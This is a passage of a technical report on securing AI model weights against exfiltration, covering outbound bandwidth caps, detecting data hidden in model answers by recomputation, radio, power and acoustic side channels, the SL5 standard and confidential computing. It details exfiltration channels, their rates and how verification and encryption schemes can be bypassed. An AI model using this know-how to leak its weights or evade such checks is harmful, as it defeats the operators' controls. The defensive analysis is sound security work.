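| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 110 | 23.3% | 19.1% |
| MATH, algebra | 85 | 27.5% | 28.6% |
| MATH, geometry | 51 | 37.3% | 28.1% |
| MATH, number theory | 12 | 72.2% | 66.7% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 15 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| MBPP (programming) | 44 | 37.9% | 36.4% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 34 | 6.9% | 10.8% |
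| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 206 | 7.9% | 6.5% |

The paper's main result is that ten bits recover 7 to 72 percent of the gap between Haiku and Opus. But averaged over the eight tests, the scheme recovered 31.6 percent with Opus and 29.5 percent in the control without it, so nearly all of the improvement came from making Haiku check its own work. In 31 percent of the successful cases, Opus had answered "yes" to every question.

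Opus also had access to the correct answer while it replied, which would not be possible in a real service. In a second version, it had to work from its own solution. That version covered a wider set of problems, including some that no model had solved, and recovery was 22.0 percent with Opus and 21.9 percent without it. It also let a judge end the questioning early, so the two versions are not strictly comparable. Asking 100 questions instead of ten brought only small and inconsistent gains.

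The scheme uses its ten bits inefficiently on AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Ten bits can represent 1,024 different numbers, so Opus could have sent the final answer itself and left Haiku to write the explanation. When answers are this short, the operator would do better to send them directly.

Rinberg and colleagues imagine a layered service in which the most capable model sends only such bits and a weaker model writes all the text. The cap on outbound data could then be extremely low, which favours the defender, but users would get little of the strong model's ability. The tests also don't show how well this would work for essays or advice, where a yes-or-no question may have no clear answer.

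### Recomputing answers to find hidden data

A low cap slows a theft but doesn't reveal it. A thief who controls an inference server could hide pieces of the weights in the wording of ordinary answers, a technique called steganography. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes catching this by checking whether the model would have generated those words.

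A seed fixes the model's random choices, so a second machine with the same model, prompt and seed should choose the same tokens. In the proposed system, a log records the prompt, seed and answer for every request, and a separate verification server recomputes a random sample of these requests. Because the server already has the finished text, it can process all the tokens together, which is typically 3 to 10 times faster than generating them one by one.

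Even without tampering, machines can produce different text from the same prompt and seed, because small rounding differences can change which token is chosen when the top candidates are nearly tied. Rinberg and colleagues sent the same prompt and seed to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 1,000 times. At about 95 percent of the points in the resulting texts, only one next token ever appeared, and at most of the others there were two. A thief could hide data in the choices between nearly tied tokens without leaving evidence of tampering.

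For each position *t*, the verification server therefore works out the set *A*ₜ of tokens that an honest machine might have chosen. The hidden data in an answer can't exceed

log₂|*A*₁| + log₂|*A*₂| + … + log₂|*A*ₙ| bits

If 98 of 100 positions allow only one token and the other two allow two each, the 100 tokens can hide at most 2 bits. If every position allowed any token in the vocabulary, they could hide about 1,600 bits. The 2-bit limit holds for any code the thief uses, provided every token stays within the permitted sets.

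Rinberg and colleagues calculated the limit for four open models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M and answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, less than 0.5 percent of the maximum capacity remained, so a theft would take at least 200 times as long. Prompts of up to 12,000 tokens weakened the results slightly.

At that setting, the check wrongly flagged 0.01 percent of honest tokens as dangerous. (The abstract gives the rate as 0.01 without the percent sign, which would mean 1 percent.) A 500-word answer has about 750 tokens, so some 7 percent of honest answers would contain at least one flagged token if errors were independent. A service with ten million answers a day could not investigate every flagged answer. It would have to add up the flags by user or by machine and look for unusual totals, and the paper leaves the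 rule for this to the operator.

Rinberg and colleagues did not stage an attack, so the paper reports no measured detection rate, but they did calculate how many answers to sample. If 1 percent of answers carry hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99 percent chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 12,460 has the same chance of including at least 100. These samples are small for a large service, but the checker must still recognise the doctored answers in them.

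The result favours the defender as long as several conditions hold:

- The verification server runs honest code, even though the attacker controls the inference servers.
- The log is complete and nobody can alter it. An answer that leaves without a record escapes the check.
- The attacker can't predict which answers the verification server will sample.
- The attacker can't choose the seeds. Otherwise the attacker could encode data in the seeds, and recomputation would find nothing wrong.
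- No data leaves by other routes, such as the timing of messages or radio emissions.

The first condition is hard to meet because an attacker skilled enough to take over every inference server may also reach the verification server. That server needs the weights too, which creates one more copy to protect. Rinberg and colleagues suggest isolating it almost completely and blocking all its output except its verdicts. A diode would suit the incoming log, and the outgoing line could be extremely slow.

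The 0.5 percent figure also comes from honest answers to ordinary prompts, and a thief could look for prompts that produce more close choices. Busy commercial systems may also produce more of them. When Rinberg and colleagues repeated the 1,000-answer test with Llama-3.1-8B on their own equipment, 99.8 percent of points had a single next token, compared with about 95 percent for OpenAI's service. They did not test speculative decoding, a common technique that speeds up a model by having a smaller one draft the text. This technique can leave more room for hidden data.

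### The 1-terabyte example with measured values

The example service sends ten million 500-word answers a day, or about 7.5 billion tokens. Suppose the thief wants the 144-gigabyte copy at 1.15 bits per parameter, the smallest copy whose exam score stayed close to the original's. The table assumes the operator sets the cap at exactly the average traffic.

| Arrangement | Bits per second open to the thief | Time to send the copy |
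|---|---|---|
| Plain text, thief uses the whole line | 2.8 million | 5 days |
| Plain text, a tenth of every answer is hidden data | 280,000 | 48 days |
| Arithmetic coding, thief uses the whole line | 126,000 | 3.5 months |
| Short rewrites and arithmetic coding, thief uses the whole line | 44,000 | 10 months |
| Recomputation, hidden data at the measured limit | 6,900 | 5 years |
| Ten bits per request, thief uses the whole line | 1,200 | 31 years |

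All these times halve for a thief who accepts the 0.58-bit copy. If large models remain usable at 0.1 bits per parameter, they shrink by a factor of more than 11, and arithmetic coding alone would delay the thief for only nine days. The row for rewrites also applies a ratio from mathematics problems to general conversation, where the ratio may be worse.

The gains from coding and recomputation don't multiply. The limit on hidden data is about 0.08 bits per token, however compactly the operator sends the text. Plain text uses 32 bits per token and coded text uses 1.45, so recomputation reduces the share of a coded line that a thief can use by a factor of 18, not 200. The two measures are still worth combining because they fail in different ways. If the attacker takes over the verification server, the theft would still take 3.5 months because of the lower cap. Coding also makes simple text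 filters less useful, since almost any string of bits decodes into fluent sentences, but recomputation would reveal that the model didn't generate them.

Even after compression, this service's output exceeds RAND's suggested limit of 50 gigabytes a year. Arithmetic coding reduces the output from about 11 terabytes a year to 500 gigabytes, and rewriting brings it to about 170 gigabytes.

None of the three experiments involved a live service under a hardware cap. A real cap would need room for busy hours, message headers and answers that the front end failed to decode. No one has measured how customers would react to shorter answers, or how quickly staff would notice a real theft among the false alarms.

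## Measured leakage through radio, power and sound

An outbound cap counts only the bits that pass through a known cable. A running computer also gives off radio waves, heat, light and sound, and it changes the current in its power line. Any of these can carry data around a data diode. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a survey published by the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists the routes that could carry data out of a machine room quickly:

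- radio waves and light in the air
- light in optical fibres, including fibres that nobody has declared
- sound in the air, in solids such as racks and floors, and in cooling water
- electrical signals in power lines and cooling water
- people who carry storage media or plant devices

In most experiments, a program already running on the computer varies the computer's emissions to encode data, and a nearby receiver decodes them. An intruder who controls an inference server could run such a program. An eavesdropper can also record a computer doing its normal work. This requires no access to the computer's software, but the eavesdropper can't choose what leaks.

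### Rates from ordinary computers

Radio is the fastest of these channels. In *BitJabber*, Zhan, Zhang and Koutsoukos used the radio signal that a desktop computer's memory gives off. With an antenna and an inexpensive software-defined radio close to the computer, they received 300,000 bits per second with an error rate of less than 1 percent. Through a 15-centimetre concrete wall, with the computer half a metre from the wall, they received 100,000 bits per second. The signal was usable up to about 3 metres from a metal case and more than 8 metres from a case with a glass panel. *NoiseHopper* describes another radio channel, which has a rate of 100,000 bits per second and a range of about 5.5 metres, and can pass through a wall.

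Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) reached much further in *TEMPEST-LoRa* by using emissions from video cables. They used commercial receivers for LoRa, a long-range radio standard for sensors. They reported a top speed of 21,600 bits per second and a top distance of 87.5 metres, but not both at once. Operators can remove this channel by leaving monitors unplugged. The result still matters because an attacker could use a LoRa receiver that someone else has already installed nearby.

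Power lines carry data more slowly. *PowerHammer* (2018) used a sensor clamped around a computer's power cable. A desktop computer sent 1,000 bits per second without errors. A server sent 100 bits per second without errors, but at 500 about a quarter of the bits were wrong. At the electrical panel, where the signal mixes with noise from other equipment, the desktop's rate fell to 10 bits per second.

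The table shows how long some of these channels would take to send either the 144-gigabyte compressed copy of the example model or a 256-bit encryption key. It also includes a hard drive's indicator light, from *LED-it-GO* (2017), and a USB port's power supply, from *SPECTER* (2026). The magnetic result comes from MIRI's survey.

| Channel | Receiver and distance | Bits per second | Compressed model | 256-bit key |
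|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio from memory | Antenna beside the computer | 300,000 | 44 days | 1 millisecond |
| Radio from memory | Antenna behind 15 cm of concrete | 100,000 | 4 months | 3 milliseconds |
| Radio from video cable | LoRa receiver or software-defined radio, 40 to 132 m | 180 to 21,600 | At least 20 months | At least 12 milliseconds |
| Hard-drive light | Optical receiver in line of sight | 4,000 | 9 years | 0.06 seconds |
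| Power line, desktop | Clamp on the computer's own cable | 1,000 | 37 years | 0.3 seconds |
| Power line, server | Clamp on the server's own cable | 100 | 365 years | 3 seconds |
| Magnetic field | Sensor 1.5 m away, through a metal cage | 40 | 900 years | 6 seconds |
| Power line, desktop | Clamp at the electrical panel | 10 | 3,700 years | 26 seconds |
| USB power | Phone or other attached device | 0.2 to 1 | At least 37,000 years | 4 to 21 minutes |
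| Heat | Neighbouring computer, 40 cm | 8 an hour | 16 million years | 32 hours |

RAND's suggested limit caps how much data the example model's servers can send by cable. An unshielded machine that leaked as fast as Zhan and colleagues' desktop could send 24 times that much by radio, so an operator who sets a strict cap on the cable also has to control radio emissions.

The experiments may overstate the danger in a real data centre. Yu, Fu and colleagues point out that most radio tests assume ideal surroundings and equipment that stays in one place. Zhan and colleagues used desktop computers in an office, while an AI server sits among many others that give off similar signals.

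Results also depend heavily on the receiver. Guri (2018), in *BeatCoin*, gives a rate of 1 to 2 bits per second for an older radio channel, GSMem, when a mobile phone receives it. With a dedicated receiver, GSMem's inventors had reached 1,000 bits per second with under 0.1 percent errors. Zhan and colleagues repeated that test with cheaper equipment and got 4.7 percent errors, or 38 percent through a wall. (Random guessing would get 50 percent wrong.)

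### Hidden transmitters, extra fibres and people

Purpose-built equipment can send data much faster than a computer's accidental emissions can. MIRI cites tests in which ultrasonic devices sent 800,000 bits per second through 0.7 metres of air and 180,000 through 6 metres. Sound carried 17 megabits per second through 63.5 millimetres of steel, fast enough to send the compressed model in about 18 hours. In another test, it carried 4 megabits per second across layers of steel and water, rather than along a pipe.

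The evidence on electrical signals in cooling water is weaker. MIRI calculates that they could carry hundreds of kilobits per second, but gives no measurement and says nobody has independently checked the figure. It puts the rate for ordinary power-line modems at several megabits per second or more. An attacker would have to get such a modem into the building, so guards and inspections matter more than network design.

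An undeclared fibre bypasses the diode, and even a declared one can carry more than its owner expects. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) explain in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that a sender can hide data in the phase or polarization of the light, which a monitor may not measure. Converting the light to an electrical signal and back removes data hidden in either. The Fox Crypto diode already does this, but it doesn't remove data hidden in the timing of messages.

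A person who takes ten minutes to walk out with the 1-terabyte model on a storage drive is faster still, moving data at about 13 gigabits per second. People can also carry data out unknowingly. Guri describes how malware on an isolated computer can hide a secret on a USB drive that the owner plugs in for a legitimate reason. When the owner later connects the drive to an online computer, malware there sends the secret to the attacker.

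### Eavesdropping on normal operation

In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) recovered model parameters at very close range from the radio emissions of a graphics processor's tensor cores, the circuits that do most of the arithmetic in modern AI. In a separate, exploratory test on language models, the processor's emissions still leaked information 100 centimetres away, through glass. These results are a reason to shield the machines, but they fall well short of showing that someone could steal a whole language model from the next room.

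Power use can reveal a model's design. *Energon* (2025) reports that several language models of different sizes had distinct patterns of power use when run on an NVIDIA A40, a data-centre processor. This information has some value to a thief, who needs the architecture as well as the weights. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) covers attempts to recover prompts and answers from the radio emissions of models on small devices. Such an attack would threaten users' privacy even if the weights were safe.

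### The Shannon-Hartley limit

However clever the attacker, physics limits how fast a noisy channel can carry data. The Shannon-Hartley theorem gives the maximum rate as

*C* = *B* × log₂(1 + *SNR*)

*C* is the capacity in bits per second. *B* is the bandwidth in hertz, the width of the range of frequencies the signal can use. *SNR* is the signal-to-noise ratio, the signal power divided by the noise power. Real equipment always stays below this limit.

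The formula gives a defender three ways to reduce *C*. Shielding weakens the signal before it reaches a receiver. A filter on a power cable reduces *B* by blocking some frequencies. Added noise makes the signal harder to distinguish.

Making the signal ten times weaker reduces *C* by only a third if the signal starts out 1,000 times as strong as the noise, but by almost 90% if it is already much weaker than the noise. To limit a 1-gigahertz band to 1,000 bits per second, the defender has to make the signal about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise.

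Metal blocks radio waves very well. MIRI calculates that a radio wave at 800 megahertz loses almost nine-tenths of its power in 7 micrometres of mild steel, so a sheet 1 millimetre thick blocks practically all of it. The weak points of a metal enclosure are the doors and the openings for air, cables and water. Magnetic fields at very low frequencies can pass through the metal, but their small bandwidth means they carry data slowly.

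Power cables are harder to protect because they have to let the mains current through. MIRI notes that commercial high-security filters typically still pass frequencies in the kilohertz range. With 10 kilohertz of bandwidth and a signal as strong as the noise, one cable can carry 10,000 bits per second. A group of eight AI racks has 64 such cables, which together can carry 640,000 bits per second.

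MIRI proposes adding noise that the defender's own sensors can subtract, so the defender can still detect a hidden signal. It expects the noise to reduce the channel's capacity to tens of bits per second per cable. Zhan and colleagues warn that ordinary random noise works less well against their radio channel, and recommend noise that imitates the pattern of the memory's clock.

### Kilobits per second for under 1 percent of the cost

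MIRI aimed to limit leakage rather than stop it completely. It gave the example of a model with 70 billion parameters at 8 bits each, or 560 billion bits. At 5 kilobits per second, the weights would take about three and a half years to leak, or about six months if compressed to 1.15 bits per parameter. The 1-terabyte example model would take about 51 years, or just over seven with the same compression.

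According to the survey, operators can limit leakage to a few kilobits per second with metal enclosures, filters, added noise, sensors and inspections. MIRI estimates that the equipment for a group of eight racks would cost $35,000 to $150,000, or 0.1 to 0.5 percent of the racks' assumed $32 million price. The estimate excludes guards and inspections. Taking apart a sample of ten racks could destroy hardware worth tens of millions of dollars.

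The estimate comes from a three-week study of published research, not from a working installation. MIRI couldn't determine what the power filters would cost in mass production, and recommends that anyone interested build a prototype and have experts attack it. The leakage target applies to each rack or group of racks. If 100 groups each leaked 5 kilobits per second, a thief who could collect a different part of the weights from each would have the compressed example model in 27 days. Shielding around the whole building would make that harder.

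More basically, MIRI was studying how countries could check each other's compliance with an AI treaty. In that setting, the suspected cheat owns the data centre and loses if inspectors catch it even once, so a moderate chance of detection may be enough to deter it. But a thief who is caught after copying the weights still has them.

Random inspections are more likely to catch a treaty cheat who needs many hidden devices than a thief who uses only one. If a share *p* of the racks contains a hidden device and inspectors check *n* racks at random, they find at least one device with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, provided that they never overlook one. If a treaty cheat needs devices in 5 percent of its racks, checking ten racks gives a 40 percent chance of catching it. The chance is only 1 percent for a thief with one device among 1,000 racks.

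A company protecting its own weights has the advantage of choosing the equipment and controlling the building, while MIRI's inspectors have to work in a building that their opponent owns. The company still has to worry about dishonest staff and suppliers.

### The SL5 standard's rooms and inspections

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires all equipment on the SL5 Network to stand in "Red Zones", rooms based on American rules for handling highly sensitive intelligence. The main requirements are:

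- Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous, soundproofed barrier. Windows are allowed only where safety codes demand them, and they need radio and optical shielding.
- Radio shielding and dedicated power equipment keep signals inside, following the US government's TEMPEST rules on emissions. Racks that process protected weights also need shielded enclosures that meet a specification from the National Security Agency, NSA 94-106.
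- Staff remove or disable all wireless functions. Cameras, microphones and video-conferencing equipment are forbidden.
- People enter through two interlocking doors, and those without the highest clearance need an escort throughout. Guards must respond to alarms within 5 minutes if protected material is in the open, or 15 if it is locked away.
- Cables that carry traffic from a Weight Enclave out of the room run through hardened or alarmed conduits, even if the traffic is encrypted.
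- Staff test a sample of AI accelerators before accepting them. They also inspect critical hardware before its first use and periodically afterwards, with methods such as X-rays and electrical tests.

These rules cover most of the routes in MIRI's survey, but the standard doesn't yet specify how much the shielded racks must weaken a signal, or how to isolate power and cooling systems that several Red Zones share. MIRI reports that some enclosures built to NSA 94-106 weaken radio signals by a factor of ten billion, but doubts that an AI rack could easily match this, because it needs so much air, power and fibre. MIRI suggests letting the cooling water fall through the air into an electrically grounded tank, which would interrupt both sound and electrical signals.

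Another open question is whether a company can credibly certify its own rooms. Under the current draft, its own security staff would approve them.

### Why slow leaks matter for keys

A limit of 5 kilobits per second offers little protection for short secrets. At that rate, a 256-bit key would leak in a twentieth of a second, and a 500-word description of a training method in about five seconds. Guri demonstrated the risk by sending a 256-bit cryptocurrency private key out of an isolated computer within seconds.

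Leaking an encryption key can expose the whole model. The SL5 standard sends large files between enclaves on encrypted drives, and a thief who copies one of these drives can't use it without the key. If a program inside the enclave leaks the key by radio, a thief with a copied drive can get the weights without sending any parameters through the capped cable. Changing the keys every day wouldn't prevent this, because a key can leak in less than a second.

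The better protection is to store keys where software on the server can't read them. The SL5 standard requires accelerators in Weight Enclaves to keep keys in a separate secure component that the host computer can't access, so a program planted on the host has no key to transmit. But the component must not reveal the key through its own emissions. MIRI recalls that researchers worked out in 2013 how to steal encryption keys by listening to the high-pitched sounds a computer makes while using them.

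## Encrypted weights and confidential computing as an alternative

If weights stay encrypted from the store to the accelerator, an intruder who copies them along the way can't use them without the key. A 256-bit key can protect a terabyte of weights, but it is small enough to leak almost instantly. With ordinary encryption, the weights must also be decrypted before the accelerator can compute with them. Confidential computing hardware keeps data encrypted outside a protected area of the processor and proves which code runs inside it, so unencrypted weights exist only in that area. An operator with this hardware might reasonably ask what a diode still adds.

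### From encrypted file to running model

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) contains a reference design by an AI security company and an AI developer. It assumes that the attacker controls everything outside the protected area, including the server's operating system and the network. NVIDIA has a similar design for developers who want to run their models in a customer's building without letting the customer copy them. With some details from NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the sequence is:

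1. The model's owner encrypts the weights and gives the key to a key service, with rules about which software may receive it.
2. The encrypted file travels to the inference server. It can wait in ordinary storage, since it is useless without the key.
3. The server starts a small program, the loader, in the protected area. The hardware calculates a hash of each piece of software as it starts.
4. The key service sends a new random number. The hardware signs a report that contains this number, the hashes, the state of the accelerator and a temporary public key from the loader. This step is called attestation.
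5. The key service checks the signature and compares the hashes with its list of approved software. The random number shows that the report is new and not a recording of an earlier one.
6. If everything matches, the key service encrypts the weight key with the temporary public key and sends it back. Only the loader can open it.
7. The loader decrypts the weights and passes them to the accelerator, over an encrypted link if the accelerator supports one.

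Some accelerators can decrypt the weights themselves, so the main processor never handles them unencrypted. Others have no protection of their own, so the weights travel the last few centimetres to the accelerator unencrypted.

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) described a version of confidential computing for accelerators that do not fully support it. A small loader runs in its own virtual machine and accepts only programs that several engineers have reviewed. The rest of the inference software runs outside that machine and can change often without endangering the weights. This suits a public service better than the frozen software of RAND's secure data centre. Anthropic called the plan early research. The plan relied on the company's data-centre providers for physical security and for the hypervisor, the software that separates the virtual machines.

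### Risks in the design

Attestation proves which code is running, but not that the code is safe. A flaw in how the loader reads its input could let an attacker run programs inside the protected area, where the weights are unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore advise keeping the loader small and removing third-party software it doesn't need. They also warn that malicious code added on the computers that build the loader would carry valid approval.

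The key service is at least as attractive a target. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to run it. A cloud provider's key service is the most convenient, but an attacker who takes over the owner's administrator account can edit the rules and decrypt the weights without attacking an accelerator. A service on the owner's machine avoids that risk, but the owner has to build it well and secure its connection to the servers. If the service runs inside the protected area, the key never leaves that area. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's 2024 report as effectively requiring this third option for SL4 and SL5. It is awkward with some current products because their protected areas have no permanent storage, so the service would have to run without interruption to keep its keys.

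An attacker can also use old software. If the key service still approves a loader version that the owner retired because of a flaw, the attacker can start that version, pass attestation without forging anything, and exploit the flaw once the key arrives.

A thief can also keep an encrypted copy for years and wait for the key to leak or the cipher to fail. This matters less over time for most models, because newer ones overtake them.

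### Accelerator support and slowdowns

NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists support for confidential computing on the company's last three generations of accelerators, Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin. On the Vera Rubin NVL72, the protection covers a whole rack. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for the first general release of its packaged design cover specific models, including the H100, H200 and B200. Some of these work only with one accelerator per protected machine. The protection doesn't extend beyond the group of protected accelerators, so traffic between racks, which travels over ordinary networks, needs separate encryption.

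Published slowdowns from confidential computing range from almost nothing to more than a third. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested a rented cloud machine with one H100. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested the same eight-B200 server with the protection on and off.

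| Accelerators | Model and software | Output lost |
|---|---|---|
| One H100 | Mistral-7B | 15% |
| One H100 | Qwen3-30B | 17% |
| One B200 | Qwen3-8B, standard software | 34 to 39% |
| One B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, modified software | Usually about 1%, at worst 6.5% |
| Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, modified software | 1.5% |
| Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, modified software | About 3%, or 14% with short answers |

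Wang and colleagues report the H100 losses as 17.7 and 21.1 percent because they divide by the slower speed. Users of the H100 also waited 22 to 28 percent longer for the first token. An operator with 1,000 accelerators would need about 176 more to offset a 15 percent loss, but about 31 more to offset a 3 percent loss.

Asad and Grunseid traced most of the worst slowdowns to communication between the main processor and the accelerator. Each instruction the processor sends takes about 12 microseconds longer with protection on. One common serving program sends about 185 instructions for each token the model writes, which adds 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally takes 4.5. In an artificial test, a step took 2.41 times as long as normal when its instructions were sent separately, and 1.04 times as long when they were bundled into one. Standard software also makes the accelerator wait while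 each token travels back to the processor, and the modified version removes that wait. Encrypting traffic between accelerators adds overhead that software can reduce but not remove.

Both authors work at Confidential.ai, which has an interest in reporting low overhead, but they explain what causes the overhead and publish their bad results too. Their best figures apply to a carefully tuned system. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) puts the usual overhead at 10 to 20 percent, citing measurements from 2024 and 2025. The H100 results fall in that range.

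Encryption also slows loading. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes per second to each accelerator in one test and 3.5 in another, compared with 51.6 without protection. If eight accelerators each load an eighth of the example model at once, loading takes 13 to 36 seconds instead of 2.4. The 10-gigabit diode needs more than 13 minutes to deliver the file, so the extra half-minute hardly matters.

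### Attacks on protected processors

Neither speed study tested whether the protection works. Since 2023, researchers have published dozens of attacks on processors, including Intel's and AMD's, that isolate a protected area on shared circuits. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe the main methods of attack in general terms. A program on the same machine may infer secrets from how the protected code uses shared parts such as the cache, a small fast memory. A person with access to the machine may read data from its memory chips.

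An attacker can get the contents of protected memory or, worse, the secret key that signs attestation reports. With that signing key, the attacker can forge a report for a machine that has no protection, and the key service will send that machine the key that decrypts the weights. Opening one server could therefore expose models on servers the attacker has never reached.

Vendors try to block some of these routes. In protected mode, NVIDIA restricts precise timers and turns off tools that record the accelerator's activity, since both could reveal secrets. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* notes that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks, such as those that require a probe on the hardware. This is a serious omission for a developer worried about state intelligence services. The standard also notes that Blackwell relies on the main processor's protected area to isolate memory and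 verify code, so a flaw in an Intel or AMD chip can undermine the accelerator too.

Sources disagree about whether the weights are encrypted in the accelerator's own memory. Asad and Grunseid say they are, while Jain and colleagues write that the hardware controls who may read this memory but stores the weights there unencrypted. Jain and colleagues' account is more convincing, since encrypting that memory would slow every calculation. A person who could read the memory chips directly would therefore bypass the protection.

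### CloakLM and shuffled memory

CloakLM is software from the Georgia Institute of Technology that makes stolen memory harder to interpret. Jain and colleagues designed it to counter two earlier attacks on unprotected accelerators. In Hermes, an attacker taps the link between processor and accelerator and rebuilds the model from the traffic. In TunnelS, a computer outside the service uses a modified driver to copy the accelerator's memory while the link is idle. Both attacks require the serving software to store each layer in one piece and in order.

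CloakLM removes that order by loading the layers in random sequence, scattering their 2-megabyte pages across memory and filling the idle link with meaningless traffic. The serving program keeps a map of where everything is, so the model still runs normally.

In an imitation of TunnelS, Jain and colleagues rebuilt up to 11 gigabytes of an unprotected model in about eight hours. With CloakLM, they could not rebuild even 64 megabytes in the same time. They also simulated Hermes against a small image classifier, and shuffling reduced the stolen copy's accuracy from about 90 percent to 50 percent, no better than guessing. The meaningless traffic increased the time to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes.

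CloakLM had no measurable effect on serving speed, apart from short pauses when it reshuffled the memory. It added 9 seconds to the loading time of a model with 8 billion parameters and 36 seconds for one with 30 billion. At that rate, a trillion-parameter model would take about 20 minutes longer to load, although nobody has tried one.

Jain and colleagues present this as a way to make theft harder, not to guarantee secrecy. They assume that the server's software has not been compromised, because an intruder who controls it can read the map. Their attack also reassembled the model by trying different page orders until the output was right. The example model has 500,000 pages, far too many for that method, but a patient thief might match neighbouring pages by statistical patterns in their numbers. Jain and colleagues didn't test such an attack.

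### The two approaches by attacker

The table compares two designs. One is a partition with a diode from the weight store and a cap on outbound traffic. The other is a service that uses confidential computing but has no limits on its network.

| Attacker | Diode and outbound cap | Encrypted weights and confidential computing |
|---|---|---|
| Network intruder | Can't reach the store through the diode; can send out a server's copy only at the capped speed | Gets only encrypted files, unless the loader or key service has a flaw |
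| Hostile host software | Can read the weights on its server, but the cap still applies | Can't read the weights; can stop the service |
| Person with physical access | Can bypass both with a new cable or a stolen drive | Can't use a stolen drive without the key; may be able to read accelerator memory |
| Flawed accelerator firmware | The cap still applies | The protection may fail completely |
| Approved code misused to leak | The cap still applies | Little protection, because the code is allowed to use the weights |

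Encryption provides some of the same protection as the diode. If the store holds only encrypted files and the keys are elsewhere, an intruder who reaches it can't run any of the models. The intruder could still delete files or swap one for another, and might find unencrypted research data nearby. The diode prevents an intruder coming from the inference side from doing any of this. An operator who has encrypted everything and keeps good backups has less to lose by giving up the diode than by giving up the outbound cap.

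The cap on outgoing bandwidth matters most when confidential computing fails. Even if the firmware exposes the unencrypted weights, sending out the 144-gigabyte compressed copy at 1 megabit per second would take 13 days. The cap also helps against the composition attacks described in the SL5 standard, which leak data by combining approved operations. Besides a fixed set of verified operations, the standard suggests that the accelerator's firmware could attest to the whole sequence of tasks, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design. Anthropic suggests it may add a bandwidth limit for servers that hold unencrypted weights, so it doesn't treat encryption as a full replacement either.

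Encryption protects the copies of the weights that a partition leaves exposed. If the staging server's copy is encrypted, a technician who removes the drive or an intruder who copies the files gains little. The weights are then unencrypted only in the accelerators, which still need guards and locked rooms because neither partitioning nor encryption protects well against a skilled person who can open the machines.

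### Getting the key past a diode

Combining a data diode with confidential computing creates a practical problem because attestation requires two-way communication. The weights can cross the diode without any reply, but the key service must send a random number and receive a signed report from the accelerator's server before it releases the key. If the key service is on the same side of the diode as the weight store, the diode blocks the report.

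The most direct solution is to put a key service inside the inference partition. In another version of NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the model's owner loads the keys and release rules into a key service on the customer's premises beforehand. The owner could send them through the diode, encrypted for that service, and attestation and key release would then take place entirely inside the partition. The partition would also need its own copies of the approved software and of NVIDIA's verification data, which a protected server gets through outside connections, according to NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*. Staff would have to send in updates regularly, because the local service would keep approving a flawed loader until it received notice of the flaw.

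Staff can also deliver the key separately, on a small device that two people carry to the partition, so an intruder would need both the file and the device to read the weights. For very risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights. This suits a service that changes models every few weeks, but if a server crashes at night, the accelerators lose the weights and the server can't reload them until someone reconnects the key service.

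A third option uses keys installed in advance. The SL5 standard calls for accelerators with an identity key built in during manufacture. Staff could record the matching public key for each accelerator before installation, and the store could then encrypt the weight key separately for each one. At a kilobyte each, the encrypted keys for 10,000 accelerators would add only 10 megabytes to the delivery. But the owner no longer gets a fresh report before releasing the key, so the accelerator itself has to block decryption if it is running unapproved code. An accelerator that an attacker takes over after its public key is recorded will still receive the next weight key unless staff remove it from the list.

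The operator could instead let the reports out through the same guard as the answers, to a key service that has no connection to the weight store, which would leave the store's diode intact. If a report is 10 kilobytes, 1,000 restarts a day would send out 10 megabytes, compared with 30 gigabytes of answers in the example service. The guard would need a second fixed format for these reports, and an intruder in the partition would gain a way to send malformed ones to the machine that holds the keys.

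## What partitioning costs an AI cluster in speed and upkeep

Attestation reports make up very little of the traffic inside an AI cluster. Accelerators exchange results many times a second, servers load large files, administrators adjust machines, and users wait for answers. A partition slows the cluster and adds upkeep much more when it interrupts a busy link than a quiet one, so these effects depend mostly on where the operator draws the boundary.

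### The networks inside a cluster

The network between accelerators is by far the fastest in a cluster. In the test cluster used in *WeightBridge* (Jiang, Hsia and colleagues, 2026), each server has eight accelerators and 32 network ports of 100 gigabits per second, or 3.2 terabits per second in total. Traffic to users needs far less bandwidth. MIRI estimates less than 10 gigabits per second for a pod, which is a group of several racks.

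| Network | What it carries | At the partition boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | Intermediate results and, during training, updates to the weights | Stays inside |
| Storage | Weights, training data, saved copies of a training run | Weights enter through a diode |
| Management | Restart commands, firmware, job schedules, temperature and power readings | Stays inside; patches and alarms cross separately |
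| User-facing | Prompts and answers | Crosses in both directions through guards |

Guo and Tomlinson describe the small controller on each server's motherboard, which works independently of the operating system and lets an administrator restart the server, change its startup settings and install firmware. These controllers usually share their own management network, which is easy to overlook. If that network also reaches machines outside the partition, it bypasses both the diode and the outbound cap. The partition therefore needs its own management servers, including a job scheduler and address directory.

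### Finished models and models in training

Releasing a finished model through a diode causes very little delay. The 1-terabyte example model takes about 13 minutes to cross at 10 gigabits per second, and the servers can keep answering with the old version in the meantime.

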